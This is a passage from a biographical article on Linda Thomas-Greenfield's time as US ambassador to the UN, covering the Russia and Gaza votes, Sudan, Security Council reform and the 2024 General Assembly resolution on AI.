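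The General Assembly voted on 7 April to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, by 93 to 24 with 58 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the motion passed comfortably, though with 48 fewer votes in favour than the resolution of 2 March. China, which had abstained in March, voted against, and its ambassador warned of a dangerous precedent. India, Brazil, South Africa, Mexico and Indonesia were among those that abstained, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council* (2022).

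*UN General Assembly Suspends Russia From Human Rights Council* (2022), a news agency report in The Moscow Times, took the lower total as a sign that unity against Russia was weakening. That is probably only part of the explanation, because governments had voted in March to say that an invasion was wrong, whereas this vote was to punish a member state, which many of them would not want the General Assembly to do to them. The Assembly had previously suspended only one country from the Human Rights Council, Libya in 2011.

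None of these votes stopped the war, but the International Court of Justice cited the resolution of 2 March when it ordered provisional measures against Russia two weeks later, according to United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024). A later resolution led to a register of war damage in Ukraine.

The US mission's change of position after Thomas-Greenfield left is the best evidence that the White House had set its policy on Ukraine. On 24 February 2025 the mission, now under President Trump's instructions, voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution that again demanded a Russian withdrawal. The same day it won Security Council approval for a short text that called for an end to the war without blaming Russia. The Russian ambassador called the text a "common-sense initiative", according to the United Nations. Dorothy Shea, who had been Thomas-Greenfield's deputy, was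 running the mission that day.

### Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Its fighters and their allies took some 250 hostages. Israel responded by bombing and then invading Gaza. The United States had been one of many states supporting Ukraine in the General Assembly, but on Gaza it was often one of about ten voting no. It also used its veto in the Security Council, after condemning Russia for doing the same.

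The table lists the main Council votes up to the end of 2024. It leaves out two Russian drafts from October 2023, which the United States opposed and which failed for lack of support. Robert Wood was one of Thomas-Greenfield's deputies.

| Date | Text | For–against–abstaining | US vote | Cast by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Brazilian draft for humanitarian pauses | 12–1–2 | Veto | Thomas-Greenfield |
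| 25 October 2023 | US draft on pauses and Israel's right to self-defence | 10–3–2 (Russia and China vetoed) | For | Thomas-Greenfield |
| 15 November 2023 | Resolution 2712, calling for pauses | 12–0–3 | Abstained | Thomas-Greenfield |
| 8 December 2023 | Emirati draft for a ceasefire | 13–1–1 | Veto | Wood |
| 22 December 2023 | Resolution 2720, on aid deliveries | 13–0–2 | Abstained | Thomas-Greenfield |
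| 20 February 2024 | Algerian draft for a ceasefire | 13–1–1 | Veto | Thomas-Greenfield |
| 22 March 2024 | US draft linking a ceasefire to hostage talks | 11–3–1 (Russia and China vetoed) | For | Thomas-Greenfield |
| 25 March 2024 | Resolution 2728, demanding a ceasefire for Ramadan | 14–0–1 | Abstained | Thomas-Greenfield |
| 18 April 2024 | Algerian draft for full Palestinian membership of the UN | 12–1–2 | Veto | Wood |
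| 10 June 2024 | Resolution 2735, a US text backing a three-phase ceasefire | 14–0–1 | For | Thomas-Greenfield |
| 20 November 2024 | Draft by the ten elected members for a ceasefire | 14–1–0 | Veto | Wood |

Thomas-Greenfield therefore cast two of the five vetoes and Wood cast three. Both followed the same instructions and she headed the mission, so who cast each veto has little bearing on responsibility. She defended the policy in public throughout, but what she argued inside the cabinet is unknown.

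Thomas-Greenfield's reasons for vetoing Security Council resolutions on the war in Gaza changed as it went on. In October 2023 she said that the Brazilian draft did not mention Israel's right to defend itself, and that the Council should give diplomacy time while Biden was in the region. By February 2024 her main argument was about the hostages, whose release American, Egyptian and Qatari mediators were trying to arrange in exchange for a ceasefire. She said that demanding a ceasefire without such an agreement "will not bring about a durable peace" and could prolong the fighting.

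The Algerian draft demanded the release of all hostages, but as a separate demand, so Israel would have had to stop fighting whether or not Hamas complied. The United States thought Hamas would then have no reason to bargain. Algeria's ambassador replied that a vote against the draft amounted to endorsing the violence against Palestinians. By then the Gaza health ministry had counted about 29,000 dead. Human Rights Watch had warned after the December veto that the United States risked complicity in war crimes by giving Israel both weapons and diplomatic cover.

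The United States was heavily outvoted on Gaza in the General Assembly. Members voted 121 to 14 in October 2023 to call for a humanitarian truce, and 153 to 10 that December to demand a ceasefire. Thomas-Greenfield spoke against the December resolution, saying a ceasefire then would be "temporary at the best and dangerous at worst". A year later, 158 states voted for an immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire, and the United States and eight others voted against it.

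On 25 March 2024, the United States abstained, allowing the Council to adopt its first demand for an immediate ceasefire. The resolution also demanded the release of the hostages, again without making either demand conditional on the other. Thomas-Greenfield said the United States had abstained because the resolution did not condemn Hamas. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, protested that the United States had abandoned its position, and he cancelled a delegation's visit to Washington.

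She then annoyed the resolution's supporters by calling it "non-binding". UN officials and several Council members disagreed, since the Council's decisions are binding. The United States argued that the text made demands without using the language of a formal decision. The argument had some basis, because lawyers consider wording when they judge whether a resolution is binding. But making it weakened the resolution on the day it passed, and the fighting continued through Ramadan.

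Resolution 2735, in June, was closer to what Thomas-Greenfield had said she wanted. It endorsed a plan that Biden had announced on 31 May. In the first phase, fighting would stop and Hamas would release some hostages in exchange for Palestinian prisoners. A permanent end to the war and an Israeli withdrawal would follow in the second phase, and reconstruction in the third. Fourteen members voted for the resolution and Russia abstained. Israel and Hamas took seven more months to agree on a similar deal, which took effect on 19 January 2025, her last full day in office, and broke down in March.

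That deal gives the American position some support, because negotiation freed hostages and temporarily stopped the fighting. But it does not refute the critics, because by then the health ministry had counted more than 46,000 deaths, and nobody can know whether an earlier demand from a united Council, backed by the country that supplied most of Israel's imported weapons, would have shortened the war. Israel ignored the demand of March 2024, but after the United States had called it non-binding.

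The vetoes also drew protests outside the UN. Students at Columbia University walked out when she spoke there in February 2024. That May, after student protests, the University of Vermont and Xavier University of Louisiana cancelled her graduation speeches. Xavier is a historically Black university in New Orleans, in her home state, and she had spent years trying to recruit students like its own for the Foreign Service.

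### Sudan

At Thomas-Greenfield's confirmation hearing, Senator Chris Coons asked about rising violence in Darfur, in western Sudan, after the UN withdrew its peacekeepers. She said she hoped the new UN mission, a small civilian one with no troops, would help, and promised to watch it closely. In April 2023 war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias of the earlier Darfur war. The Security Council closed the UN mission that December at the request of the army-led government, and the United States voted in favour.

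Thomas-Greenfield worked hardest at drawing attention to the war in Sudan, which governments and newspapers were neglecting. In September 2023 she went to Adré, on Chad's border with Darfur, where hundreds of thousands of refugees had arrived. There she announced about $163 million in aid and Treasury sanctions on the paramilitary commander's brother. In March 2024 she published an essay in the *New York Times* about the world's silence on Sudan. That spring she also pressed Sudan's army to reopen the Adré crossing to aid convoys, and said that if the army refused, the Security Council should consider authorising deliveries without its consent. The army reopened the crossing in August, after pressure from several governments and aid agencies. A separate US envoy, Tom Perriello, led the talks.

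Britain drafted the main Security Council resolutions on the war in Sudan. One called for a truce during Ramadan in March 2024, and another that June demanded an end to the siege of El Fasher. The United States voted for both, but the fighters did not comply with either. In November, Russia vetoed a third draft, on protecting civilians, which the other 14 members supported. Thomas-Greenfield accused Russia of playing both sides of the war.

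Critics also faulted the Biden administration for putting little public pressure on the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. UN investigators had found credible evidence that the Emirates was sending weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, which the Emirates denied. Thomas-Greenfield could not have changed the administration's policy alone, but it made American appeals to stop arming the two sides less persuasive.

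### Permanent seats for Africa

Africa has more than a quarter of the UN's members and often takes up much of the Security Council's agenda, but it has no permanent seat. It has three of the ten elected seats, which have two-year terms. In September 2022, Biden said the United States supported permanent seats for Africa and for Latin America and the Caribbean, in addition to those it had long supported for India, Japan and Germany. Thomas-Greenfield then met dozens of governments in what she called a "listening tour", according to Africa Related Inc's *FPC TRANSCRIPT*, a copy of a State Department briefing.

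On 12 September 2024 she announced the result at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research and membership organisation. The United States would support two permanent seats for Africa and one elected seat for small island states, and was ready to start negotiating on a text. She said Africa's three elected seats did not let African countries "deliver the full benefit of their knowledge and voices" (Africanews, *US backs 2 permanent seats for African nations*, 2024).

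The new permanent members would not have a veto. Thomas-Greenfield said that none of the five existing permanent members wanted to give theirs up, and argued that more vetoes would make the Council more dysfunctional. She said of the two proposed African seats, as quoted by VOA, "It's what our African partners seek". But almost 20 years earlier, the African Union had called for two permanent seats with all the privileges of the existing ones, including the veto, according to the Wilson Center's *Africa and the US "Non-Proposal" on UN Security Council Reform*.

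The timing also invited suspicion. A Reuters report republished by Creamer Media, *US supports two permanent UN Security Council seats for Africa* (2024), linked the announcement to American efforts to repair relations with Africa, where many people were angry about US support for Israel in Gaza. The Hill's *US proposes 2 permanent seats for Africa on UN Security Council* gave a more generous but compatible explanation, describing the announcement as the culmination of her nearly four years of work on the subject.

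The larger obstacle was the procedure for amending the UN Charter, which enlarging the Council requires. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to agree. The Council last grew in 1965. An administration with four months left could offer little beyond a statement of position, and Thomas-Greenfield hoped only for reform "at some point in the future", according to TRT World's *US backs two permanent, non-veto seats for Africa on UN Security Council* (2024). The statement was still a more specific commitment than earlier administrations had made, and African governments can quote it to later administrations.

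### After the UN

Thomas-Greenfield left office on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to the White House. She has since joined the board of the Council on Foreign Relations, where she had announced the proposal for African seats. She has continued to speak publicly about diplomacy and refugees, including in her interview with AFSA.

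## Technology diplomacy and the 2024 resolution on artificial intelligence

### The Security Council meeting of May 2022

On 23 May 2022, during her second Council presidency, Thomas-Greenfield chaired a meeting on digital technology. She told reporters beforehand that it was "long past time" for the Council to deal with the subject, according to Security Council Report's *Technology and Security* (2022). She also called it a new focus, which was an exaggeration. The Council had held formal meetings on cybersecurity and on technology in peacekeeping the year before, and its members had organised eight informal meetings on related topics.

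The American concept note set the modest aim of helping the Council understand how digital technology was changing wars and how the UN should adapt. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9039th meeting* (2022), shows that the three invited speakers went further. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, described online consultations in Libya, each with more than 1,000 participants. Dirk Druet of McGill University described disinformation campaigns against UN peacekeepers. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan researcher on digital rights, called for a worldwide moratorium on the sale of surveillance technology. She pointed out that nominally democratic countries were building such tools and exporting them to authoritarian ones.

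Speaking for the United States, Thomas-Greenfield said that Ethiopia had kept the internet cut off in Tigray since November 2020, and that false stories were endangering peacekeepers in Mali and the Central African Republic. She accused Russia of censoring the internet and arresting journalists to hide the truth about its invasion of Ukraine. To address surveillance, she offered export controls on companies that trade in spyware, a much weaker measure than the moratorium Nyabola proposed. She did not mention AI, though several other speakers did.

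Vasily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, replied that the West ran a "Ministry of Lies". He blamed Ukrainian shelling for deaths in Bucha and accused Western governments of helping Ukraine raise an army of hackers. He also said that Russia had first raised information security at the UN in 1998, and that it should be discussed in a General Assembly working group open to every state.

The British representative answered him on Bucha, citing satellite images that showed bodies in the streets while Russian troops held the town. Thomas-Greenfield waited until the end of the meeting to respond. "I will not go down the rabbit hole of Russia's conspiracy theories," she said, and thanked the other members for being constructive. Her response kept the meeting from ending in a quarrel but left the charge about hackers unanswered, and the Council took no decision.

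### Negotiating the AI resolution

President Biden told the General Assembly in September 2023 that the United States would work with its competitors on AI. His executive order on AI that October instructed the government to lead efforts towards an international framework. On 13 December the US mission circulated a draft General Assembly resolution. That month, Thomas-Greenfield told Axios that the aim of winning over all 193 member states was "crazily ambitious". The day before the draft was circulated, most of those states had voted for a Gaza ceasefire, which she had spoken against.

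American diplomats said they had chosen the General Assembly over the Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers. Most earlier agreements on AI had come from small or wealthy groups, such as the G7 and the OECD. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in SecurityWeek's *US Spearheads First UN Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* that the United States wanted "a truly global conversation". The choice also avoided a Russian or Chinese veto, but it meant the resolution could only be a recommendation.

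China's support mattered most, because other governments wary of American proposals might follow it. Thomas-Greenfield said in December that she had "directly engaged" with the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun. Axios' *Scoop* of March 2024 reported that she had worked since then to bring China in. The two ambassadors' conversations are not public. China had its own reasons to agree. It has many investments in developing countries, which the draft promised better access to AI, and President Xi Jinping had launched a Chinese initiative on AI governance in October 2023.

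A senior US official told the Associated Press that American negotiators had spent hundreds of hours in talks with individual countries and 42 hours in group negotiations, and had taken comments from 120 states. The text went through several drafts. Officials quoted in Khaleej Times' *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution* admitted to "lots of heated conversations" and said they had dealt directly with China, Russia and Cuba.

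Thomas-Greenfield's staff were also using AI in their own work. She told Axios that dozens of people had been reading UN documents through the night to spot wording slipped in by authoritarian governments, and that software could do it in minutes.

On 14 March 2024 she presented the draft to the press on behalf of the United States and 54 co-sponsors, 40 of whom stood with her. The UN's transcript, *Linda Thomas-Greenfield (USA) on the resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that she focused on poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education. A reporter then asked whether she condemned Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Democracy Now!'s *UNGA Considers AI Resolution as Rights Groups Condemn EU's AI Act* recorded that she began her answer by saying that the resolution was about making AI safe, secure and trustworthy, and that it had 60 co-sponsors. The draft did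 not cover military AI, so it did not apply to targeting in Gaza.

### Adoption on 21 March 2024

The General Assembly took up the draft after a commemoration of the International Day for the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, at which Thomas-Greenfield had also spoken. According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), she introduced the text and a UN official read out the countries, including China, that had joined as sponsors since its submission. They brought the total to 123, including the United States. Russia and Cuba were not sponsors, but neither asked for a vote, and the Assembly adopted the draft without one.

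At a news conference afterwards, Thomas-Greenfield said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". That was a generous description of consensus, which requires only that no member insist on a vote. Mexico, which had not co-sponsored the text, wanted to explain its position on it. By the time its delegate got the floor, the Assembly had moved on to a resolution on peace and trust, and the president refused to go back. She protested that Mexico had asked in time, but he said he had been advised that it had not.

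### What the resolution asks for

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is mainly about development. It ties AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets on issues such as poverty, health and education that UN members had agreed to reach by 2030 and were badly behind on. It calls on governments to help poorer countries with digital connections, training, computing resources, research and finance, so they can build AI systems as well as use them.

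In its strongest demand, the resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to those rights. It also encourages governments to promote the identification, testing and reduction of risks during a system's design and before its release. Other clauses cover biased data, privacy, copyright, labels for AI-generated content, and ways for users and outsiders to report faults after release.

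When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the resolution, she qualified its promise to poorer countries. The text refers to transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", and she stated for the record that the United States understood this to mean voluntary transfers. The resolution therefore supported developing countries' claim to a share in AI but did not require any American company or agency to hand over technology.

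Some of the wording appears to have softened during the negotiations. The comparison below relies on a journalist's summary of the December draft, which may have left out qualifications that the draft already contained.

| Subject | December draft, according to Axios | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Condemned misuse of AI that undermines peace or human rights | Warns of the risks of misuse and calls on states to stop using systems that break human rights law, but condemns nothing |
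| Automated decisions | Human alternatives for people whom an AI system harms | Human alternatives "where appropriate and relevant", or effective redress |
| Outside scrutiny | Feedback from third parties on safety and security flaws | Kept, and extended to reports of misuse and incidents |
| Money | Encouraged big technology companies and rich governments to pay for AI development in poorer countries | Calls for more funding and finance without singling out companies or rich governments |

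Thomas-Greenfield's speech did not reflect the change on peace. She told the Assembly that adopting the text would reaffirm that nobody should use AI "to undermine peace or repress human rights". The part about human rights is a fair summary, but the adopted text mentions peace only once, as something that AI might promote.

Axios reported in March that developing countries had won new language on threats to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. The adopted text does encourage research into how AI affects labour markets and support for workers who lose out, especially in the poorest countries. But it never mentions electricity or broadband. Its closest references are to "digital infrastructure connectivity" and "major structural impediments". A government without a reliable power grid could quote these phrases, but they do not commit anyone to building one.

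### The limits of a "first step"

The resolution binds no government, and many of its clauses only encourage states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities. According to a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), the resolution also creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no form of international governance. Two months after the resolution passed, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, adopted the first binding international agreement on AI.

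The resolution deliberately excluded military AI. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* cites an official who said the Biden administration had decided to address that subject separately. The United States was collecting signatures for its own political declaration on military AI, also non-binding, which had 54 backers by the time of the legal note. The exclusion probably made consensus much easier, but it also left out the uses of AI closest to the UN's main purpose of preventing war.

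Thomas-Greenfield anticipated such objections, calling the resolution "just the first step" and adding "I'm not overplaying it" in AP's *UN adopts resolution backing efforts*. She thought developing countries had supported it because it gave them confidence that they would be able to use the technology later. In Scripps News' *UN passes resolution to protect against malicious AI*, she described the resolution as a platform on which countries could base their own measures.

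That is a reasonable defence of a non-binding text. Governments at very different stages had agreed on a common vocabulary, and poorer countries had helped write it. She was less careful at the news conference, where she called the resolution "a massive step" towards AI that would save lives and end poverty. *Eleanor Roosevelt's prescient grasp of AI*, an ABC 17 News opinion piece apparently by her, called it "a massive first step". The resolution came with no money or deadlines, so it could not do much about poverty by itself.

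China's co-sponsorship is a good test of how much the agreement meant. The resolution demanded that states give up AI systems incompatible with human rights law. Thomas-Greenfield had accused China of genocide against the Uyghurs, and it reportedly uses AI to watch and control them. She told Scripps that China's willingness to join was "a positive sign". Roll Call noted that it was unclear whether the resolution would affect the surveillance. The text sets up no way of checking, so at most it gave China's critics a sentence to quote to its government.

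### What she said about the dangers of AI

In her speech on 21 March, Thomas-Greenfield said that AI posed "existential, universal challenges". In debates about AI, "existential" usually refers to threats to humanity's survival, but her examples were faked videos in an election year, biased algorithms that worsen discrimination, and disruption to jobs. She then spent longer on the benefits, including earlier diagnosis of disease, better flood warnings, and soil monitoring for farmers.

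She did not discuss catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills very large numbers of people, or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Her call "to govern that technology rather than let it govern us" came closest, but she was talking about the choices of governments. She did, however, name the Bletchley Declaration among the efforts the resolution built on. In that document, from a summit in Britain the previous November, 28 countries and the European Union had warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most advanced models.

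Vice President Kamala Harris had been more explicit, saying in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI safety had to cover "threats to humanity as a whole" as well as harms to individuals and communities. Harris repeated the point about catastrophic risks on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution. Thomas-Greenfield's different emphasis therefore did not come from White House reluctance to mention the subject.

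The audience is a better explanation. She needed the agreement of 193 governments, many of which feared missing out on AI more than losing control of it, and the resolution was about development. Its clauses on testing before deployment are broad enough to cover dangerous capabilities, and it mentions accidents and malicious actors. But neither the resolution nor her speech directly addressed loss of control.

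### Who did what

The policy came from the White House. An administration official quoted by Roll Call said the resolution was based on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies in July 2023. Thomas-Greenfield traced the effort to Biden's September speech. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from his executive order. On the day of adoption, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) and *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024) presented the resolution as an achievement of the administration.

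Diplomats working under her did most of the negotiating, and most of them are unnamed in the published accounts. In a 2024 statement of thanks, Japan's ambassador, Yamazaki, credited both Thomas-Greenfield and "her dedicated team".

Thomas-Greenfield herself lobbied other ambassadors, especially Zhang, recruited co-sponsors, and presented the text in public. Scripps called her instrumental. That seems fair for the breadth of support, since an ambassador's personal standing can influence a government's decision to co-sponsor, and 68 countries joined after the draft was submitted. She was not the author of the policy, and the published record does not show how much of the wording was hers.

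### After the resolution

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on helping developing countries build their AI skills and resources, again without a vote. The United States supported it, as China had supported the American resolution. The Chinese text covered this aspect of AI, the one that interested Beijing most, in more depth than the American one had. The exchange suggests that Thomas-Greenfield had found a topic on which the two governments could cooperate, but that the topic was access to AI rather than restraint in using it.

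That autumn Blinken spoke on the same theme at a UN event on AI for development. In VOA's *Improving Sustainable Development Through AI*, he said developers in poorer countries would be able to adapt AI models to local needs.

Blinken also chaired the Security Council's meeting on AI on 19 December 2024, during Thomas-Greenfield's last Council presidency. This time AI was the main subject, and the discussion returned to peace and security after the General Assembly's resolution had left military uses aside. Two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, spoke to the Council. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership and cited the first General Assembly resolution on AI as an example.

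That leadership ended a month later, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day Thomas-Greenfield left office. Other governments continued without the United States. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the effects of AI, and an annual global dialogue for governments and others to discuss how to govern it. Both came out of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024 that the American resolution had anticipated.

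In a 2025 statement at the UN, the Trump administration called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". When the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. That month Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams' *US opposes AI rules*.

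The 2024 resolution still stands. It is weak, in that it gives nobody power over AI, so the new administration has little reason to attack it. It has held up better as a first step towards further work at the UN than as a commitment by the United States, which proposed it. Thomas-Greenfield has said little in public about AI since leaving office.
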